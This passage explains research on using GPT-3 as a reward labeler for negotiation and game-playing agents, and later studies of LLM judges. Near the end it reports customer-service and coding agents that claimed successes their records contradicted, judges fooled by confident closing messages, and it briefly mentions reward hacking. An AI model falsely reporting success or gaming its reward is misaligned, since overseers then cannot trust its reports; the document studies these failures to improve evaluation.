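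People's offers also differ from random ones, so a labeler's accuracy on random offers can be a poor guide to its accuracy on real ones. Suppose a labeler mistakes the 60% user for the 30% user. The two users agree about offers below 30% and offers of 60% or more, so if offers are evenly spread, the labeler is still right 70% of the time. But in the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers gave the Responder 40% to 50% of the money. The labeler would be wrong about all of these, and its accuracy would drop below 30%. A labeler therefore needs testing on the kind of episode that the agent will meet in use.

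### Four concepts of a good outcome

In a matrix game, two players choose their actions at the same time, and a table shows what each receives for every combination of choices. Kwon and colleagues used four well-known games in which each player has two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. Their objectives were four concepts that a user could simply name:

- Total welfare: the outcome has the greatest sum of rewards.
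- Equality: both players receive the same.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the worse-off player receives as much as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

The game of Chicken shows how much these concepts can differ. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The researchers' version uses the following rewards, with the first driver's listed first.

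| Outcome | Rewards | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | (2, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the first swerves | (1, 3) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Only the second swerves | (3, 1) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Neither swerves | (0, 0) | No | Yes | No | No |

Three outcomes tie on total welfare because the payoffs in each add up to 4. The same three are Pareto-optimal, since moving from one to another always leaves at least one player worse off. Only Rawlsian fairness has a single best outcome.

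The crash (0, 0) counts as an equal outcome because both drivers get nothing, but few users who ask for equality would want it. A labeler that rejected it would be wrong under the ground-truth reward, even though it might have judged the user's intent correctly. The experiment avoids this problem by using a textbook definition as the ground truth, but the problem would arise with a real user's request.

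The concepts also differ from the usual prediction of game theory, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own action. In Chicken, the equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice are (1, 3) and (3, 1). If both swerve, the payoffs are (2, 2), but either driver could get 3 by going straight. A user who prefers (2, 2) is therefore asking for an outcome that one would not expect self-interested players to settle on.

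### Labels without examples

The researchers presented the outcomes in the prompt as options A to D and did not name the game. They told the model to think step by step and gave it the start of a definition to complete, such as "Total welfare is". As a baseline, they removed the objective and asked which options the two players should select.

| Prompt | Labeling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
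| Objective stated | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| No objective stated | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Exact rule used as reward | – | 1.00 |

The labeling score is 0 if the model names any incorrect outcome. Otherwise it appears to be the share of correct outcomes that the model named, so naming only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal in Chicken would score one third. The researchers' figures for random guessing support this reading. If two of the four outcomes are correct and a coin toss decides whether to include each outcome, then one of the 16 possible answers scores 1, two score one half and the others score 0. The average is 0.125, which is the figure they report for equality.

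Random guessing scores about 0.125 averaged over the four objectives, not far below the 0.19 for a prompt with no objective. When given no objective, GPT-3 often invented rewards that were not in the game and reasoned incoherently. Its low score is unsurprising, since the prompt didn't include what the user wanted. The baseline shows that stating the objective made a large difference.

When the objective was stated, GPT-3 completed three of the four definitions correctly. It described Rawlsian fairness as the minimum a player could get if the other player maximized their own reward. The researchers counted this as partly correct; it describes strategy, whereas the Rawlsian concept compares outcomes. GPT-3 defined Pareto-optimality correctly but still got some of the labels for that objective wrong. A user who checks a labeler by asking it to define the objective would miss such errors.

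### Scrambling the outcomes

The four games appear in many textbooks, usually with the same rewards attached to the same actions, so GPT-3 might have remembered the answers instead of working them out. To check for a bias towards the usual order, Kwon and colleagues changed which rewards went with which actions. In their scrambled version of Chicken, option A has rewards (3, 1) instead of (2, 2), option B has (2, 2), and option C has (1, 3).

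None of the four concepts depends on which actions lead to which rewards, so a labeler that worked only from the rewards would do equally well in both versions. GPT-3's accuracy fell for most of the objectives. With the usual order, stating the objective raised labeling accuracy by 48 percentage points over the baseline, and with the scrambled order it did so by 36. (The overall gain, from 0.19 to 0.61, lies exactly between these, so the averages in the table apparently combine both versions.)

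The researchers suspect that the familiar games were in GPT-3's training data and that scrambling made them less familiar. That is plausible, but the test can't distinguish it from a simpler effect of position. Moving (2, 2) from option A to option B changes both the action that produces it and its place in the list, so scrambling could also affect a model that tends to choose option A. Listing the original pairs of actions and rewards in a different order would have distinguished the two explanations.

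Most of the gain remained after the scrambling, so memory of the standard games can't explain all of it. Later work has found similar weaknesses in models that play such games themselves. The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models struggle to find the best actions in matrix games, and that the description of the game, the player's position and the size of the rewards bias their choices.

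### Why the agents did better than the labels

The agents satisfied the objective 88% of the time, although the labels scored only 0.61. An agent needs to find just one correct outcome. If GPT-3 names only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal in Chicken, the agent gets a 1 for that outcome and a 0 for the others. It learns to choose (2, 2) and counts as fully accurate, even though GPT-3 missed two of the three correct outcomes. If GPT-3 names both (2, 2) and (0, 0), its labels score 0, but the agent may still settle on (2, 2) by luck.

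How easy this makes the task depends on the number of correct outcomes. The counts below assume the usual rewards for the three games other than Chicken and reproduce all the random-guessing figures that Kwon and colleagues report.

| Game | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
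| Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The counts add up to 29 out of a possible 64, so an agent that chose at random would be right about 45% of the time. Agents trained without an objective did only slightly better, at 54%.

A more serious problem with the averages is that they can be high in these games without using the user's objective at all. In every game except Battle of the Sexes, the Rawlsian outcome also satisfies the other three objectives. An agent that always chose it would be right in 15 of the 16 combinations of game and objective, or 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the agents trained on GPT-3's labels. By the same counts, a labeler that always named the Rawlsian outcomes would score 0.72, compared with GPT-3's 0.61.

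Battle of the Sexes with equality as the objective is the one combination where the fixed answer fails, so it gives better evidence that GPT-3's labels depended on the prompt. In this game, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they go to the same event, one of them enjoys it more, and if they go to different ones, both get nothing. The only equal outcomes are therefore the two in which they go to different events. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels were perfectly accurate on equality, so they must have learned from the labels to choose one of these outcomes, even though both players get nothing. However, the researchers tuned the wording of their prompt on this same game, which weakens the evidence.

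The agents were also perfect on total welfare and scored 75% on both Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality, which is consistent with failing one game out of four. With so few games, a single wrong answer makes a large difference. The usual order gives only 16 questions, and the researchers interpreted GPT-3's free-form answers by hand, so their judgment may have affected some of the labels. The results come from a version of GPT-3, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

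In the matrix game experiments, the agent chose one of the four joint outcomes directly, so it controlled both players. In Chicken, for example, it decided whether each driver swerved, while a driver in the actual game decides only for himself. The agent observed nothing and faced no opponent, and it had 500 steps to discover which of the four choices gave a reward of 1. The matrix games therefore test the labels much more than they test the training.

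In both experiments, the stored labels also limited how the agent could exploit a labeler's mistakes. It could learn a wrong response that the labeler had approved, but it could not produce a kind of episode that the labeler had never judged. An agent that negotiates over many moves can produce such episodes, because its offers shape the record that the labeler reads.

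## Training negotiators in four styles

In a negotiation, the agent makes a series of offers, and each one affects how its partner responds. Kwon and colleagues used this longer task to test whether GPT-3 could reward a particular bargaining style. They trained their agent, Alice, in four styles and wrote a hidden ground-truth rule for each.

### The DealOrNoDeal task

The task comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two negotiators have to divide a collection of books, hats and balls that both can see. Each has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection. At least one kind of item is worth something to both sides, so they can't both get all 10 points. If they don't reach a deal, both get 0. The researchers paid online workers to hold 5,808 of these negotiations by text message. The workers reached a deal about 80% of the time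 and scored 6.0 points on average.

Kwon and colleagues replaced the messages with the five moves described earlier, such as propose and agree. The idea comes from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), in which a parser reduces a sentence such as "I am willing to pay $15" to a code, propose(price=15). A second component chooses the next code, and a third turns it into a sentence. Separating the choice of a move from its wording lowers the risk that reinforcement learning will produce degenerate language.

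Alice and her partner, Bob, exchange only the codes. When Alice sends "propose: book=1 hat=1 ball=4", she asks for one book, one hat and four balls and leaves Bob the rest.

### Training against a fixed partner

Alice and Bob start as neural networks trained on the human negotiations to predict the next move. Bob's network then stays fixed while Alice negotiates with it in 250 scenarios, each with its own items and values. Lewis and colleagues also kept the partner fixed, because their agents' language drifted away from human language when both agents kept learning.

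The setup follows earlier work by the same group, described by Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. After each negotiation, REINFORCE pushes each of Alice's moves up or down with the weight

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is the result of the negotiation (Alice's points in ordinary training, the labeler's 1 or 0 here), μ is the running average of earlier results, T is the length of the negotiation and t is the position of the move. The discount factor γ gives later moves more weight.

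Suppose 40% of Alice's negotiations so far have earned a 1, so μ is 0.4. Let γ be 0.95, the value Lewis and colleagues used. If the next negotiation earns a 1, her last move gets a weight of 0.6 and a move four steps earlier gets 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.49. If it earns a 0, the weights are −0.4 and about −0.33. Her points don't appear in this calculation, so training rewards a good deal only if the style requires one.

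In the 2021 experiments, Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained only on the human negotiations were passive, while agents trained further on points kept making their partner the same unfair proposals. Neither training method lets a user choose how the agent bargains.

### The four hidden rules

Kwon and colleagues took inspiration for the styles from earlier literature on negotiation and defined them as follows.

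| Style | Rule | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice does not make the same proposal more than once | Process |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal | Process |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob | Outcome |
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob | Outcome |

The text of each episode ends with both sides' points, so a labeler only has to compare those two numbers to check a style defined by outcome. To check a style defined by process, it has to compare Alice's offers with one another.

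The difference also matters for Alice, who can't see Bob's values and so doesn't know during the negotiation whether a deal would put her ahead of him. She has to learn which kinds of offers usually do. She can satisfy the versatile rule without Bob's help, for example by accepting whatever he proposes. To satisfy the stubborn rule, she needs Bob to turn down her first offer, because she can't repeat an offer he has accepted. So the stubborn rule gives her a reason to open with a demand he will refuse.

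In the researchers' labeled examples, making the same offer twice is enough to count as stubborn. By that standard, every negotiation is either versatile or stubborn. However, a negotiation that ends in a tie is neither competitive nor push-over.

### A hat, a book and three balls

Kwon and colleagues show how the four trained agents negotiated in the same scenario, with these values:

| Item | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
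|---|---|---|
| One hat | 7 | 7 |
| One book | 0 | 3 |
| Three balls | 1 each | 0 |

There are 16 ways to divide the items. If Alice gets the hat, she has at least 7 points and Bob has at most 3, from the book. If Bob gets the hat, he has at least 7 points and Alice has at most 3, from the balls. The style therefore depends on who gets the hat, and eight of the possible deals are competitive while the other eight are push-over.

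| Alice gets | Bob gets | Points (Alice–Bob) | Style by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and balls | Book | 10–3 | Competitive |
| Hat | Book and balls | 7–3 | Competitive |
| Everything | Nothing | 10–0 | Competitive |
| Balls | Hat and book | 3–10 | Push-over |
| Book and balls | Hat | 3–7 | Push-over |
| No deal | No deal | 0–0 | Neither |

The 10–3 and 3–10 deals are the only Pareto-optimal ones. In every other deal, one side holds something that is worthless to it but valuable to the other. The two sides can't compromise on the hat, so a competitive agent has to win it and still get Bob to agree. If the talks fail, Alice gets a 0 under both outcome rules, no matter how hard she bargained or how much she offered.

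The trained agents did the following.

| Alice's training | Negotiation | Points (Alice–Bob) | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | She asks for the book and the hat, then for the book and two balls. Bob accepts. | 2–7 | Versatile, push-over |
| Push-over | She asks for the book and the balls. Bob asks for the book and the hat, and she accepts. | 3–10 | Push-over, versatile |
| Competitive | She asks for the book and the balls. Bob asks for the book and the hat. She insists on the hat and the balls, and he accepts. | 10–3 | Competitive, versatile |
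| Stubborn | She asks for the hat and one ball five times, then for the hat alone. Bob disagrees. | 0–0 | Stubborn |

All four agents satisfied the rule for their own style, but three satisfied the versatile rule, including two that Kwon and colleagues had trained for other styles. The versatile rule requires an agent not to repeat an offer, which is easy in a short negotiation.

The versatile agent's deal was also poor for both sides. Alice kept a book that was worth nothing to her and 3 points to Bob, and she left him a ball that was worth nothing to him and 1 point to her. If they had swapped the two, Alice would have scored 3 instead of 2, and Bob 10 instead of 7. A user who wanted a flexible negotiator would presumably mind the lost points, but the versatile label gives both deals the same reward.

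### Cases where the rules don't fit the words

The rules also produce odd labels for some of the negotiations in Kwon and colleagues' prompt for the stubborn style. In one, Bob proposes to take all three balls and Alice agrees at once, which gives her 1 point and him 9. She counts as versatile under the rule because she made no proposal and so couldn't repeat one. An agent that ended every negotiation without making an offer would also count as versatile, though most people would probably expect a versatile negotiator to try several approaches.

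In another of these negotiations, Alice gives up a book worth 10 points to Bob and 3 to her, and she insists on everything else and gets it. The result is 7–10, which makes her a push-over by the rule. But she couldn't have won more than 7 points without taking the book, which would have left Bob with nothing. She made a good trade that happened to benefit Bob more, yet under the rule, it counts the same as a deal in which she gives everything away.

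The stubborn rule covers a wide range of behavior too. An agent that repeats a fair offer once gets the same label as one that repeats an outrageous demand twenty times. The score also doesn't depend on the result. The stubborn agent in the hat scenario received the maximum score for a negotiation that left it with nothing, but the working mother in the researchers' example wants a stubborn agent to get her a livable wage.

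High accuracy on these rules therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 labels negotiations as people would. In a pilot, ten users judged the agents by their own idea of a style.

### Three examples with reasons

To produce the three judged negotiations for each style, Kwon and colleagues trained an agent on points, let it negotiate with Bob in three scenarios, and sampled from the results. They made sure the three examples didn't all have the same label, and they used different scenarios to train Alice. They expected the longer text to be a challenge, partly because language models tend to give too much weight to the end of a prompt.

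The researchers say that they gave GPT-3 only examples and no definitions. These are the three examples for the stubborn style:

| What Alice does | Points (Alice–Bob) | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one proposal, then repeats it | 9–0 | Yes | She repeatedly suggested the same proposal |
| Makes one proposal, which Bob accepts | 9–4 | No | She did not repeatedly suggest the same proposal |
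| Makes three different proposals | 7–10 | No | She did not repeatedly suggest the same proposal |

The verdicts alone would fit several rules. For example, the only "yes" is also the only case where Bob gets no points and the only one where Alice makes exactly two proposals. The explanations rule out these readings by stating the hidden rule almost word for word. GPT-3 had to notice that the reason applied to new negotiations and check each one for repeated offers, but it did not have to work out the rule from the verdicts.

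The explanation for "versatile" was less exact, at least in the example that the researchers print. It says that Alice was versatile "because she suggested different proposals". This agrees with the rule when she makes two different offers, but not in some other cases:

| Alice's proposals | Hidden rule | Literal reading of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two different ones | Versatile | Versatile |
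| One or none | Versatile | Not versatile |
| Two different ones, then the first again | Not versatile | Versatile |

A labeler that took the explanation literally would therefore be less accurate under the hidden rule, even though its reading of "versatile" is arguably closer to the ordinary meaning.

### Labels and trained agents

The averages across the four styles, from three training runs each, were as follows.

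| Source of the reward | Labeling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Exact rule | – | 0.84 |

Agents trained with GPT-3's labels did almost as well as agents trained with the exact rules. The gap between 0.80 and 0.84 is weak evidence of a real difference, because the results varied a lot (the reported spreads are 0.33 and 0.27).

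Agents trained on the exact rules failed in about one negotiation in six. Some of these failures came from the competitive style, where the agents ended more negotiations without a deal. Kwon and colleagues note that agents trained on GPT-3's labels can outperform those trained on the exact rules, especially for the competitive and stubborn styles, where the labels were nearly perfect. They attribute this to reward hacking or chance during training. Chance seems more likely when the two sets of labels are almost identical.

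The supervised baseline labeled all three of its training examples correctly but only half of the new negotiations. This neural network received the items, both sides' values, the moves and the final split as structured data. The researchers argue that this made its task easier than reading text, but the task may have been harder for the outcome styles. Their description of the input mentions the final split but not the points, so the network would have had to learn from three examples to multiply items by values and compare the totals. GPT-3 could read the totals in the text, as "9 points" and "4 points". The baseline also received no explanations.

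Its results for single styles suggest that this mattered. The baseline had a labeling accuracy of 0.58 on stubborn, compared with 0.97 for GPT-3. The baseline must have scored around 0.70 on versatile, as explained below. Since it averaged 0.50 over all four styles, it must have averaged about 0.36 on competitive and push-over, which is worse than guessing. An agent trained on labels that are wrong most of the time learns to do the opposite of what the user wants, so it isn't surprising that the baseline's agents were even less accurate than its labels.

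The baseline, a classifier without prior knowledge of language, needed hundreds more judged negotiations to match GPT-3's labels, and few users would judge that many.

### The versatile case

Versatile was the only style on which the baseline labeled about as well as GPT-3. The baseline labeled 96% of the negotiations "no", when about 70% deserved that label, and the agent trained on its labels was much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's. If both figures describe the same negotiations, the baseline's accuracy was between 66% and 74%, depending on how many of its "yes" labels were correct.

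In a run of 250 negotiations, 4% is only ten "yes" labels. If 30% of the negotiations were versatile, 75 should have been labeled "yes". Even if all ten of the baseline's "yes" labels were correct, only 13% of the versatile negotiations received a 1. The other 65 received a 0, the same as the negotiations in which Alice repeated herself.

The agent could learn little from this. In the update formula, a running average of about 0.04 gives each "no" a weight of up to −0.04 and each "yes" a weight of up to 0.96. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from about ten negotiations, and misjudging one of them can push Alice in the wrong direction. Under the exact rule, 75 negotiations would have carried weights of up to 0.70.

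GPT-3 apparently mislabeled roughly three cases in ten, but its errors evidently left more of the signal intact. After Alice was trained on its labels, 99% of her moves in a typical negotiation differed from one another.

Oddly, though, GPT-3 did much worse on versatile than on stubborn. If the rules are opposites, a labeler that can find repeated offers for one style should be able to for the other. The looser explanation may account for some of the difference, but the negotiations also differed because Alice behaved differently in each training run. Relabeling the same negotiations with only the explanation changed would separate these causes. The researchers did vary the prompt's wording, but for the stubborn style, where GPT-3 already did well.

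### Differences in behavior

Kwon and colleagues also measured advantage, diversity and agreement rate for the agents trained on GPT-3's labels. Advantage is Alice's points minus Bob's. Diversity is the share of her moves in a negotiation that are unique, and the agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

| Style | Advantage | Diversity | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 0.99 | 98% |
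| Push-over | −2.95 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 0.74 | 88% |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 0.52 | 82% |

Some of these differences follow from the rules. A competitive agent that has learned its rule must have a positive advantage, and a versatile one must have high diversity. These figures confirm that training worked, but they are not independent evidence that the styles resemble what people mean by those terms.

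The other figures are more informative because the rules don't fix them. The stubborn agent usually scored more points than Bob, although its reward didn't depend on points, and it failed to reach a deal more often than the other agents. That is roughly what one would expect from a stubborn person. The agent's advantage averaged 1.36 points but varied widely, with a spread of 2.24. The versatile agent scored almost the same as Bob on average, so its 2–7 loss in the hat scenario was not typical.

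The competitive agent reached a deal in 88% of negotiations. Its rule requires a deal, so it could have satisfied the rule in at most 88% of them. The push-over agent's rule also requires a deal, and that agent always reached one. The stubborn agent had no incentive to reach a deal, because its rule rewards repeating an offer whether or not Bob accepts it.

All of these figures depend on Bob, and people may react differently. Lewis and colleagues trained agents to score points by negotiating in ordinary sentences, then tested them against a simulated partner and against people. The version that also planned ahead reached a deal with the simulated partner 94% of the time, but with people only 57% of the time. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often walked away with 0 points rather than give in.

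A partner trained on ordinary human negotiations has seen little of this behavior. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues argued that such a partner responds poorly to new moves and so fails to punish bad tactics. They used a simulated expert to supply better responses to moves unfamiliar to Bob, then trained Bob on those responses. The four styles were trained against a Bob without this extra training, so the stubborn agent's 82% agreement rate could be much lower against people. GPT-3's labels would not change, because the agent would still be repeating the same offer in the text.

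## What happens when the prompt, the examples or the model change

GPT-3's labels for the stubborn style were 97% accurate with a prompt that Kwon and colleagues had written. A user would choose different examples, give different reasons and perhaps use a different word for the style, so the researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time and measured the accuracy again. They also tried a smaller model. All of these tests used models from 2022 or earlier.

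### One example fits many rules

In the ultimatum game, removing the explanation from the single-example prompt lowered labeling accuracy by 31.67 percentage points on average, which is about 16 more wrong labels on 50 test proposals. The trained agents' accuracy fell by 28.8 points.

This is probably because a single verdict is consistent with several rules. Suppose a user approves when the agent rejects $25 out of $100. Of the five users the researchers constructed, only the one with the $10 limit would disagree. The next table shows how three of the remaining rules apply to new offers, where "unfair" means below half.

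| New offer | Reject under 30% | Reject under 60% | Reject unfair offers under $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 out of $100 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| $120 out of $300 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| $110 out of $400 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. After seeing an example, a learner should weigh each rule by

P(rule | example) ∝ P(rule) · P(example | rule)

All three rules predict the rejection of $25 with certainty, so P(example | rule) is 1 for each and the example leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the example, they are the same after it. The learner then gives a probability of 0.5 that this user would accept $40 out of $100, based only on its prior about people in general.

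An explanation such as "because $25 is less than 30% of $100" leaves the 30% rule as the only possible one. A second example can do the same, since a user who accepts $40 out of $100 can't be following either of the other two rules. But to choose that example, the user has to think of the rules the labeler might confuse with hers.

Some explanations narrow down the rule more than others. "Because $25 is less than $30" also fits a fixed limit of $30, which would give different answers for any other sum. "Because the offer is unfair" fits all three rules in the table.

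Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested this kind of ambiguity directly. Their models included text-davinci-002, the labeler that Kwon and colleagues used. Each sentence in their test had two features that could determine its label. For example, if "The researcher is in the museum" gets an X and "The bear is in the meadow" gets a Y, then X could mean that the sentence mentions a human or that it mentions an indoor place. The model saw one example of each label, then labeled a new sentence.

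When the instruction left out the relevant feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, which is about what guessing would give. People made no mistakes on five of the six tasks when the instruction named the feature, and text-davinci-002 did nearly as well. Like a reason attached to an example, an instruction can name the relevant feature, though the two are not quite the same.

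More examples also helped. Given up to 20 examples and no informative instruction, text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, but considerably worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples rule out all but one feature and then makes no mistakes. So GPT-3 could learn a rule from verdicts alone, but inefficiently.

Tamkin and colleagues found that when the relevant feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, people got every answer right without being told to look for it, but the models did not. They suggest that negation stands out to people. A user may therefore think her examples make the rule obvious because she notices a feature that the labeler gives no special weight.

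*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) suggests that one possible role of explanations is to specify the task further, which helps identify the right model among several candidates. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), reinforcement learning agents trained on tasks where several features predicted the reward equally well. When the agents also had to predict explanations, the explanations influenced which feature they relied on later, once the features no longer occurred together. Those agents learned from explanations over many episodes, whereas a prompted labeler gets them once.

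### The task description

Kwon and colleagues also removed the part of the ultimatum prompt that describes the game.

| Prompt | Change in labeling accuracy | Change in agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One example with an explanation | +8 points | +9 points |
| Ten examples without explanations | −4.4 points | −5.3 points |

On 50 proposals, these changes amount to about four and two labels, in opposite directions, so the researchers reasonably drew no conclusion about whether the description helps. The ultimatum game is also an easy test, because a judged example already shows most of how the game works. Negotiation records are harder to follow without the rules, and the researchers did not repeat the test on them.

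### Other words for "stubborn"

For the negotiations, the researchers varied three parts of the user's prompt, using three variants of each.

| What changed | Variants | Labeling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original prompt | 0.97 |
| Name of the style | "Headstrong", "obstinate", "froward" | 0.91 |
| Example negotiations | New ones with mixed verdicts, all "yes" or all "no" | 0.93 |
| Explanations | Two other plausible sets, or none | 0.79 |
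| Supervised baseline | – | 0.58 |

The difference between 0.91 and 0.93 means little, since both have a reported spread of 0.28. The drop to 0.79 is larger, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanation matters most.

Part of that drop presumably comes from the variant without any explanation, but that variant can't account for all of it. The researchers report that every variant did better than the baseline, so the prompt without explanations scored above 0.58. If 0.79 is the plain average of the three variants, the two reworded sets averaged less than 0.90. The prompt therefore scored at least seven points lower, on average, with reasons that a user might plausibly have given than with the researchers' own, which nearly repeated the hidden rule.

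This also makes the good results for the other changes less surprising. If an example comes with the explanation that Alice repeatedly made the same proposal, the labeler hardly needs to know what "froward" means. It also doesn't matter much that all three verdicts are "yes", although a learner given only the verdicts might conclude that everything deserves a "yes".

The researchers describe the labeler as quite robust to different prompts. That is fair for "stubborn", the one style they tested, but GPT-3 already labeled that style almost perfectly, and it has a simple rule behind it. For "polite" or "considerate", a change of wording could change the criteria the labeler applies, and there would be no exact rule to check the labels against.

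An accuracy of 0.97 may not be a sensible target for such objectives. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had completed their tasks. Pairs of students agreed on only 88.4% of the labels, even though task completion is a more factual question than politeness.

### How many examples a small classifier needs

Ten examples were enough for the supervised baseline in the ultimatum game. For the negotiations, Kwon and colleagues kept adding labeled examples to the original three and retraining the classifier. It needed hundreds more to become about as accurate as GPT-3 was with three.

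The added examples were balanced between "yes" and "no", so a user may have to judge more negotiations than the number of examples suggests. If only 30% of negotiations show the style she wants, she has to judge about 500 to find 150 positive ones. A classifier with some prior knowledge of language might need fewer examples.

### A smaller language model

The researchers also replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. They report the results as average differences across the negotiation styles. If these differences are in percentage points, the approximate accuracies are as follows.

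| Labeler | Labeling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.50 | 0.33 |

GPT-2's labels were 24 points better than the baseline's, but its agents were 2.7 points worse. A user who compared only the labels would have chosen GPT-2 without getting better agents.

Kwon and colleagues expect models larger than GPT-2 to close the gap with GPT-3. Size may not be enough, because the GPT-3 model they used, text-davinci-002, had also been trained with human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues found that large models without this training and small models with it both did poorly, even when the instruction named the relevant feature. Only models that were both large and trained with feedback came close to human performance.

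### Tests with newer models

Nobody can rerun these experiments on the original labeler, text-davinci-002. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the model would no longer be available from January 4, 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the one-change tests with models from 2025 or 2026 either. The closest studies vary the prompt or the model on other judging tasks.

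Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, had models judge records of customer-service agents in a simulation. Some agents had claimed a success that the database contradicted. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for two of the five models:

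| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.488 | 0.576 |
| Agent's closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| Checklist of five criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| Only user requests and tool outputs | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| Instruction to go through the record turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Full task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 |

The 0.640 is the best result for any of the five models. With 295 records, differences of a few hundredths could be chance, but no prompt made any of the judges reliable. Even the full specification, which is about as clear as a stated objective can be, helped only a little. Unlike GPT-3 in the ultimatum game, which mainly lacked the user's rule, these judges had the rule and still misread the record, largely because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success.

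The same prompt change can also help one model and harm another. In a second test, the judges saw only the calls that coding agents had made to various apps, and had to distinguish false claims of success from honest reports of failure. Advani added a reminder to the prompt that only reading data can't complete a task that requires a change. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.394 to 0.537, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.368 to 0.274, further below what guessing would score.

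Mohammadi (2026) reports a much more favorable result in *trajectory-judge*, which inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A model with 14 billion parameters, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. These faults didn't change the reply, so the model received the same input as for the correct runs and flagged those just as often. When told to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It must also have received the steps, so this test changed the record as well as the instruction. Faults inserted one at a time are probably easier to spot than the failures that agents produced on their own in Advani's records.

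Small classifiers look better in this newer work than they did against GPT-3. On the customer-service records, a simple word-based classifier trained on labeled examples reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it was trained on airline cases and tested on retail cases, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind brought it back to between 0.79 and 0.83. That is again about a hundred or more judgments, but here they gave the classifier a clear advantage over the prompted models.

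*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines the effect of rewording the objective. Han and Kim had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, rate texts and conversations, then had a model rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. Agreement with human experts showed no detectable change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

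The rewriting model had no access to the human ratings, so it could make the criteria more precise without knowing what the experts meant by them. Similarly, if a user asks a model to sharpen her description of "polite", several labelers may then agree with one another on an idea of politeness that isn't hers.

Explanations from a person should supply the missing information, but there is little recent evidence on whether they do. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether selected passages explained the predicted outcome of a human rights case. Their prompts included a legal expert's explanations, either as brief comments or in polished form. Nearly all combinations of model and prompt reached only fair agreement with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The researchers consider even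 these scores unreliable because the sample had just 30 documents.

*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on reasoning problems. The method picks representative examples of a model's mistakes, checks that a written explanation corrects each one, and puts a summary of the explanations in the prompt. In the best case, this removed 83% of the errors left by step-by-step reasoning. A user could similarly explain a few of a labeler's wrong verdicts before training starts, though a negotiation style, unlike a reasoning problem, may have no correct answer.

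Newer models have also been tested in the ultimatum game, but as players rather than judges. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes a small test of four models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, with ten games per condition. Proposers described as "selfless" should have kept no more than 30% for themselves, but did not do so consistently across the models. This is only a hint that different models can still interpret a one-word objective differently, because acting on a description is not the same as judging by one.

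Changing the model can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes as well as the number. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on expert-labeled records of web agents. Kev-4B, a small model specialized in such decisions, recognized 88% of the real successes, but only 65% of the episodes it passed were successes. The general language models were stricter. Of the episodes they passed, 77% to 89% were real successes, but they recognized only 35% to 65% of the successes.

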